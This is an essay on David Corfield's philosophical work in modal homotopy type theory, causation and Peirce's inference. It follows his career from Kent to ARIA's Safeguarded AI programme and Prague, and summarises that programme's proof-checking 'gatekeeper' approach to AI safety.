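A *dependent* type varies with an element of another type. For each animal x there is a type Leg(x), which has four elements if x is a dog and two if x is a hen. Dependent types can also be used to treat presupposition. In 1905 Bertrand Russell analysed "The present king of France is bald" as false, because part of its meaning is that such a king exists. In type theory, we may use the expression "the present king of France" only after proving that France now has exactly one king. Without that proof, the sentence makes no statement, much as Peter Strawson argued against Russell in 1950. According to Bartlett (2013), in *Philosophy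 Talks in Oxford*, Corfield used this example in a talk, along with the question "Have you left off beating your wife?", which presupposes that the listener has a wife and has beaten her.

*Homotopy* type theory, which emerged by about 2012, treats types as spaces and proofs of identity as paths. Two points can have several paths between them, so two things can be identical in several ways. The type formed from {a, b} and {x, y, z} is identical to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} in 120 ways, one for each way of matching their elements. Homotopy type theory therefore already includes the information that categorification had to add to the equation 2 + 3 = 5.

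### "Possibly" and "necessarily" for any type

Philosophers usually apply "possibly" and "necessarily" to whole propositions. Corfield (2018), in *The ubiquity of modal types*, asked why these words should not apply to any type, since people also speak of "possible outcomes" and "necessary steps". His earlier blog post *Modal Types* (2013) considered a director who, while casting, calls someone "a possible Hamlet".

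Suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which a theatre company performs in London and one in which it performs in Leeds. Ann and Bob are available to play Hamlet in the London world, and Cat, Dan and Eve are available in the Leeds world. The type H(w) of available Hamlets then has 2 elements when w is the London world and 3 when w is the Leeds world.

The *dependent sum* of H consists of the possible Hamlets, each a pair of a world and someone available in it. There are 2 + 3 = 5 such pairs: London with Ann or Bob, and Leeds with Cat, Dan or Eve.

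The *dependent product* consists of functions that choose, for each world, a person available there. There are 2 × 3 = 6 of these functions, such as "Ann if London, Cat if Leeds". Each is a casting plan that works wherever the company performs, and this is the basis of "necessarily".

The ordinary true-or-false case follows if we let a proposition P have one element in a world where it is true and none where it is false:

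| Where P is true | Elements of the sum | Elements of the product | Possibly P | Necessarily P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both worlds | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | True | True |
| One world | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | True | False |
| Neither world | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | False | False |

For "possibly", we ignore the difference between one element and two, and ask only whether the sum has any.

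H varies from world to world, but its sum and product do not. As nLab's *necessity and possibility* explains, we turn these operations into modal operators by attaching the same sum and the same product to every world, so that we can compare them with H there. In the London world, each of the 6 plans picks out one of the 2 available actors, and each of those actors gives one of the 5 pairs. For propositions, these two steps are the principles that whatever is necessary is true and whatever is true is possible.

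Corfield's contribution was to explore what philosophers could do with this construction, which he did not claim to have invented. He and Schreiber discussed it on nLab's forum in November 2014, where Schreiber supposed that someone must have stated it before, and nLab's page cites a 2006 work by the logician Steve Awodey.

In his 2018 slides, Corfield used the dogs of a species as the "worlds", which need not be whole universes. If there are two dogs, each with four legs, the sum contains 8 legs and the product contains 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose a leg from each dog. "Front right leg" is one such choice, and "the last leg to have left the ground" is another. But only "front right leg" is part of the species' body plan, so someone who sees it pointed out on one dog knows how to find it on the next. Corfield compares "front right leg" to a rigid designator, the philosopher Saul Kripke's term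 for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world. In *Modal Types Revisited*, Corfield (2018) posted a draft chapter on the blog. One reader, who had never made sense of possible worlds as metaphysics, much preferred a local range of relevant situations but found some of the notation confusing.

The example of the dogs also leads towards geometry, the subject of the book's last chapter. With infinitesimally close points in place of the dogs, a rule for continuing from one to the next can express a differential equation. Further modalities describe how the points of a space cohere. In his 2023 slides, Corfield called the use of such a logic to formulate M-theory, a proposed unification of string theories, the "high point" of his initial project.

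In the same slides, Corfield says he once expected categorification to lead from propositional logic to predicate logic and then to modal logic, but later scrapped that sequence. The Hamlet example suggests why, since the same two operations work on both truth values and sets of actors, so modality is not a further step after either. It requires more than one mode of reasoning, here with and without reference to a particular world, and ways of passing between them. Corfield credits this view to Shulman. Corfield's 2018 slides already showed homotopy and modality as separate additions to ordinary logic, so his earlier mistake does not undermine the book.

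### Reviews and the cost of learning it

Published reviews say little about whether the book succeeds. Hirokazu Nishimura's 2020 review for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature, is friendly but mainly summarises the chapters. A longer review in *History and Philosophy of Logic* (2022) begins by calling the title "perhaps intimidating".

The title points to the main objection, which is that philosophers may not gain enough to justify learning the formalism. Corfield himself warned in the discussion under Bartlett's post that anyone hoping to be a pioneering philosopher-logician would need a "vast background" in category theory, type theory and homotopy theory. Shulman replied that people can learn homotopy type theory without the classical mathematics behind it, and that some of the best people in the field were graduate students with less to unlearn. This makes the formalism look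 easier to learn, but graduate students in mathematics have different training from most philosophers.

The benefits vary from problem to problem. One of Corfield's examples is an old puzzle. The number 8 is necessarily greater than 7, and the number of planets is 8, yet it does not seem necessary that the number of planets is greater than 7. In type theory, "8" has the same value in every world, while "the number of planets" can vary, so we cannot swap them after "necessarily" just because they agree in our world. This is correct, but Russell and Kripke had already given solutions that rest on much the same distinction.

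A more promising case comes from the philosopher Reina Hayaki. Someone without an older brother imagines having one who works as a banker, then says, "He could have been a concert pianist." "He" refers to nobody in the actual world. Corfield suggests treating the conversation as a list of assumptions, each of which may depend on earlier ones. The list first gains a brother, then his job. To understand the second sentence, we remove the job and keep the brother. Corfield suggests handling counterfactuals the same way, by removing assumptions until the "if" clause can be added. Type theory isn't the only solution, since Hayaki had already handled the brother with nested trees of worlds, but it has the advantage that the same lists also deal with the king of France.

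The new logic meets some of the criteria Corfield had applied to groupoids, since it connects and reorganises existing work, but it has not solved a famous old problem. That may be enough to justify learning dependent types. It is a weaker argument for the homotopy part, because none of the examples about Hamlet, dogs, planets or brothers requires more than one way for two things to be identical. The homotopy part matters more in mathematics, where it supports the view that mathematics is about structures. Corfield's later research proposal fits this division. Its title drops "homotopy", and only one of its six planned studies, the one on symmetry, explicitly uses homotopy type theory.

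Philosophers were slow to respond. In the proposal, Corfield called the book a "solitary and very early philosophical foray". In March 2023, as he was turning to applied category theory, he told young philosophers that he was glad to have learned category theory and that it should be easier for them, "but never underestimate the inertia".

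## From Kent to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and on to Prague

### Leaving Kent

On 6 March 2023 Corfield announced a talk he would give three days later to the Topos Institute, a category theory research centre in Berkeley. He added that "storm clouds" were gathering over the humanities at Kent and that the university was offering staff incentives to leave. He expected a brighter future for category theory in philosophy, but wrote that it might come too late for him. By then he thought that philosophers might find it hardest to ignore successes in applied category theory, the use of the subject since about 2010 in fields such as epidemiology and robotics.

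Around the same time, he proposed a research network on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for the field. He called the network PhACT, for philosophically applied category theory. His main example was causation, where applied category theorists had diagrams of causal networks and philosophers had argued for decades about what a cause is.

His draft proposal on nLab, *PhACT, Philosophically-Applied Category Theory*, lists the rival theories of causation. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient recovers. The drug caused the recovery on a probabilistic theory if it made recovery more likely, and on a counterfactual theory only if the patient would not have recovered without it. The two theories disagree if a second doctor was standing by with the same drug. A diagram with an arrow from "drug" to "recovery" doesn't show which theory its author had in mind.

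Corfield said on the server that money from outside the humanities would be welcome. Someone, apparently Baez, replied that the most violent arguments there were about the ethics of applied category theory, so ethics might be where the field most needed philosophers.

In June 2023 Corfield introduced a seminar at Kent with talks by Baez and Toby St Clere Smithe, who had written a doctoral thesis on the mathematics of the "Bayesian brain". In his slides, Corfield presented the thesis as a way to unify all his academic interests, from type theory and machine learning to psychoanalysis. His post at Kent ended in July 2024. He explained in *Moving On From Kent* that the university was short of money and was cutting several programmes, including philosophy.

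A month before he left, he gave a talk on what philosophers could offer AI. In *Philosophy and Innovation*, Corfield (2024) said of the applied category theorists now working on causality, learning and cognition, "They're stepping into our territory!" One slide showed Safeguarded AI and its £59 million budget, so he knew of the programme before he lost his job. By October it was funding him. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency selected projects from people who had answered its funding calls, so Corfield presumably applied. There is no known source on whether anyone invited him to apply or how much ARIA paid him.

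### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, started from a weakness in two common safety checks. Evaluators put a finite list of questions to an AI model, and "red teams" of skilled users try to provoke it into unsafe behaviour. Either method can find a fault, but Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that finding none gives little assurance about untested situations. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that limits the probability of an unsafe outcome for every starting condition in an infinite family.

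One of the programme's suggested applications is an AI controller that balances an electricity grid. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, then a specification, for instance that the chance of a blackout in any year is below 1 in 1,000. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. A trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it, even if the search is very hard. This arrangement acts as a "gatekeeper" that lets the controller operate only within the agreed limits.

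Like Vapnik's guarantee, which Corfield had studied in Tübingen, this one depends on an assumption, in this case that the model is right. If the engineers' model omits the damage that heatwaves can do to power lines, the proof remains valid but the power may still fail. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which requires writing them in a language that people can read and computers can check.

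The programme's theory strand, TA1.1, was responsible for designing such languages. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects in the strand, which together were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Corfield's project was "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". According to ARIA's summary, reprinted in Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), he would explore graded modal logic, type theory and causality with the other teams, and develop conceptual tools for the programme.

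The choice of topics makes sense. A graded modality attaches a quantity to a word like "possibly", so "the grid may fail" can become "the grid fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000". Type theory rules out nonsense such as adding a voltage to a number of customers. The models also need causality, because they must predict what happens when the AI intervenes. For example, power stations run hardest when demand is high, but turning one on doesn't make people use more electricity. The summary is much vaguer about what Corfield would deliver.

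### Peirce's beans

Corfield also used the time to work on an idea from 2017. The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that explains it. Corfield (2025), in *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, matches these to three ways of completing a triangle of arrows. Peirce's own example of a bag of beans illustrates the idea well, though Corfield's notes use other examples.

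Let A be the beans in someone's hand, B the beans that were originally in the bags on a shelf, and C the colours white and black. An arrow f from A to B maps each bean in the hand to its place in a bag. Two more arrows, g from B to C and h from A to C, give each bean's colour. The triangle is complete when f followed by g equals h.

In deduction we know f and g, and compose them to get a unique h. For example, if the beans in the hand came from a bag of white beans, they are white.

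In induction we know f and h and look for g, which category theorists call an extension. Suppose someone draws two beans from a bag of five and both are white. Any suitable g must assign white to those two, but each of the other three can be white or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, including "All the beans in this bag are white".

In abduction we know g and h and look for f, which is called a lift. Suppose we have a white bean from one of two bags. The first bag held five white beans, and the second held two white and three black. The bean could be any of the seven white ones, so there are seven lifts, and five of them lead to the first bag.

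The triangle doesn't determine which extension or lift to choose. Corfield warns that it is all too easy to devise a lift, such as by blaming witchcraft for a disease in one's cattle. For induction, he points to the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives each unsampled item the label of the sampled item most like it. The counterpart for abduction would be a rule that assigns each observation a default explanation, such as that every white bean came from the first bag. We can then test the explanation by deducing something else from it. For example, if the first bag's beans are also unusually large, the white bean should be large too, and we can measure it.

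Corfield also tries relations, which, unlike functions, provide a standard answer. Given which countries some patients have visited and which diseases they have, we can link a country to a disease whenever every patient who went there has it. This is the largest set of links that the data don't contradict. But it also links any country that no patient has visited to every disease, because there is no counterexample, even though there is no evidence for those links either.

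A bigger difficulty is that Peirce thought abduction begins from the facts, with no particular theory in view. A lift requires g and B from the start, so it describes a choice among explanations that are already available. The first doctor to suspect germs had to come up with B. Corfield recognises this, and the last part of his notes considers cases where the reasoner starts with a single arrow, or even a blank sheet, and has to form the missing concepts. He calls that part "very sketchy", though perhaps the most interesting.

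### Two counting machines

DOTS, the double operadic theory of systems, is more central to the programme. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) presents it as a single framework for many kinds of system. An operad is a collection of operations that each combine several inputs into one output, as a wiring diagram combines several machines into one larger machine. "Double" refers to a second kind of arrow, which compares systems instead of joining them.

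Corfield explained both in a talk in Prague on 3 February 2026. His slides, *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, are dated 3 February 2025, but this must be a slip, since they cite a paper from October 2025. One example is a machine that reads 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even (state 0) or odd (state 1). A 0 leaves the state unchanged, a 1 flips it, and the output is the current state. Corfield wires two copies together to make a machine that counts modulo 4, going 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0.

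Whether this works depends on the wiring. In the simplest version the first machine reads the outside input, the second reads the first one's output, and both update at the same moment:

| State (first machine, second machine) | Count | Next state if the input is 1 | Next state if the input is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 2 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 3 | 00 | 10 |

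The count is right when every input is 1. But a counter of 1s should ignore a 0, and here a 0 can move the count from 1 to 3, because the second machine flips whenever the first one's output is 1, even if no new 1 has arrived. We can fix this with a gate that passes a 1 to the second machine only if the outside input is also 1. Each machine was working correctly, so checking them separately would not have revealed the problem.

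The second kind of arrow lets us replace a system by a simpler one. If we ignore the second machine, what remains behaves like a single parity counter, so anything we prove about a parity counter is true of the first machine. We can't ignore the first machine in the same way, because the second machine's behaviour depends on it. When the input is 0, the second machine stays at 0 if the first is at 0, but moves to 1 if the first is at 1.

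Engineers use the same trick to prove stability. A marble rolling in a bowl with friction may follow a complicated path, but its total energy can only fall, so it never climbs above the height from which it was released. Corfield treats such arguments, known as Lyapunov methods, as maps from a complicated system to a simple stable one. The hope is to combine both kinds of arrow to derive the safety of a whole system from that of its parts. In Prague he still described this as something the programme expected to achieve.

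### Causes, internal models and emergence

Two months later, Corfield (2026), in *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*, set out philosophical questions that DOTS raises, including one about causality. In the counting machines, influence runs along a wire from the first to the second. Other systems have no such direction. For example, we can join a model of people catching a disease to a model of people recovering from it by declaring that the infected people in both are the same. Neither model drives the other. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that physics has no use for causes, whereas medicine and law could hardly do without them. Corfield asks how much the difference between the two kinds of wiring matters, and what it implies about causality and time.

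He had already argued with Baez about this in September 2025. In *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories*, Corfield (2025) wanted to know what all the systems covered by DOTS have in common, because he saw in DOTS "a kind of formal metaphysics". Baez complained that he was blurring a distinction as plain as the one between even and odd numbers. A directed wire can split, for instance, because a machine can send copies of one signal to two others. Corfield replied that logical distinctions "may be transcended in a sense". Baez was himself helping to write epidemiology software that would need both kinds of wiring, and he found Libkind's existing way of combining them "a bit ad hoc".

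Corfield also asks what a system must represent about its surroundings to function well. He distinguishes a world that always responds to the system the same way, one whose responses change on their own, and one whose responses depend on what the system has done before. Examples would be, respectively, a light switch, a road that ices over and a customer who remembers being cheated.

His third question is about emergence. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Corfield suggests comparing the result of simplifying the whole system with the result of simplifying its parts and then joining them. In the Prague slides he mentioned reachability as a property for which the results can differ.

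Suppose, for example, that a western road map has one-way roads from a to x and from y to b, and an eastern map has one from x to y. Neither map contains a route from a to b, but together they contain a–x–y–b. The summary "no route from a to b" is correct for each map, but someone with only the two summaries could wrongly conclude that b, which might be a dangerous state, can't be reached from a. This isn't emergence in Broad's sense, because anyone with both full maps can find the route. But engineers often have to rely on summaries, so this weaker notion may be more useful for safety work.

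Finally, Corfield asks which formal languages the field should promote. He lists seven type theories, including modal homotopy type theory, the subject of his 2020 book. Paseau, who reviewed Corfield's first book, has since argued, together with Owen Griffiths, that there is one true logic. Corfield leans the other way, suggesting that "perhaps we need to inhabit a polyglottal world."

### Whether to work on AI at all

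Some of Corfield's friends were uneasy about the money. In his February 2025 post, Baez said he avoided AI because he disliked hot topics and because people were mainly using it to make the rich and powerful more so. In the comments, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked Corfield what ARIA was like to work with. Leinster was suspicious of its management-speak and its apparent links to the military and intelligence world.

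Corfield answered that it had mostly been "great fun" to talk with so many people who think in terms of category theory. He added, "I've been given no reason to be suspicious of anything troublesome", and said he had no reason to think the programme's very ambitious goal unworthy. His answer is useful testimony about daily life in the theory strand, but it doesn't settle Leinster's question about military links, since a theorist may never learn who uses the work.

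Baez returned to the subject that August in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez 2025). He was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety and not on making AI more powerful, but pointed out that they could also stay out of AI altogether. His own experience shows how hard that is, because mathematics he had developed for modelling epidemics helped to inspire DOTS. Matteo Capucci, another researcher in the programme, replied that nobody working at this level of abstraction can rule out harmful uses, so the best course is to encourage good ones and be politically active. This is a strong argument against the idea that staying out of AI frees a mathematician from responsibility for harm, but a weaker reason to join this programme in particular.

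Corfield did not take part in the August discussion. In his slides from June 2024, February 2026 and April 2026, he treats safety as a technical goal and does not discuss how dangerous advanced AI might become. The 2024 talk was about what philosophers could contribute. He noted, for example, that researchers who design neural networks around symmetry draw on Klein's geometry but not on the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who connected Klein's ideas with perception. Cassirer held that we recognise a tune in a new key because we detect what stays the same when the key changes.

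### A narrower programme, and Prague

In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's other blog, reported that Dalrymple had cut off "all but a few teams" from the main project and left them free to do what they wanted. DOTS continued as one of three priorities. A week later, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that because AI was advancing faster than expected, ARIA no longer needed to fund a separate team to develop the AI side of the workflow and would expand the mathematical toolkit instead.

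Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for that team to the toolkit and chose cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The effect on Corfield seems to have been small. Baez did not name the teams that Dalrymple had cut off, so Corfield may have been among them, but he did not lose his funding. When Ammann took over, ARIA announced that contracts, funding and objectives in the toolkit strand would stay the same. In August 2026 ARIA still listed his project as active, though it had closed seven of the other 21 projects. He had also kept working on the subject, and in June 2026 he revised *Categorical systems theory*, a set of technical notes in which he looks for a general theory of how systems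 can compose.

By then Charles University had awarded him his next post, a Donatio chair for two years from September 2026. The scheme supports researchers who can bring new ideas to their fields, according to Charles University's *Donatio Universitatis Carolinæ Chair* (2025). His host was Tomas Petricek, a computer scientist who works on programming systems. Petricek was a lecturer at Kent from 2018 to 2022, according to his *Academic Experience*, so he and Corfield overlapped there for four years, though it is unclear whether they worked together.

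The chair is in the Faculty of Mathematics and Physics, so Corfield had again found support outside the humanities. Before the February visit, Petricek wrote to colleagues in several departments to arrange meetings, adding that Corfield would surely be happy to visit the Institute of Philosophy too. Kofron forwarded the letter to the computer scientists ten minutes before the talk (Kofron, 2026, *David Corfield visit in Prague*).
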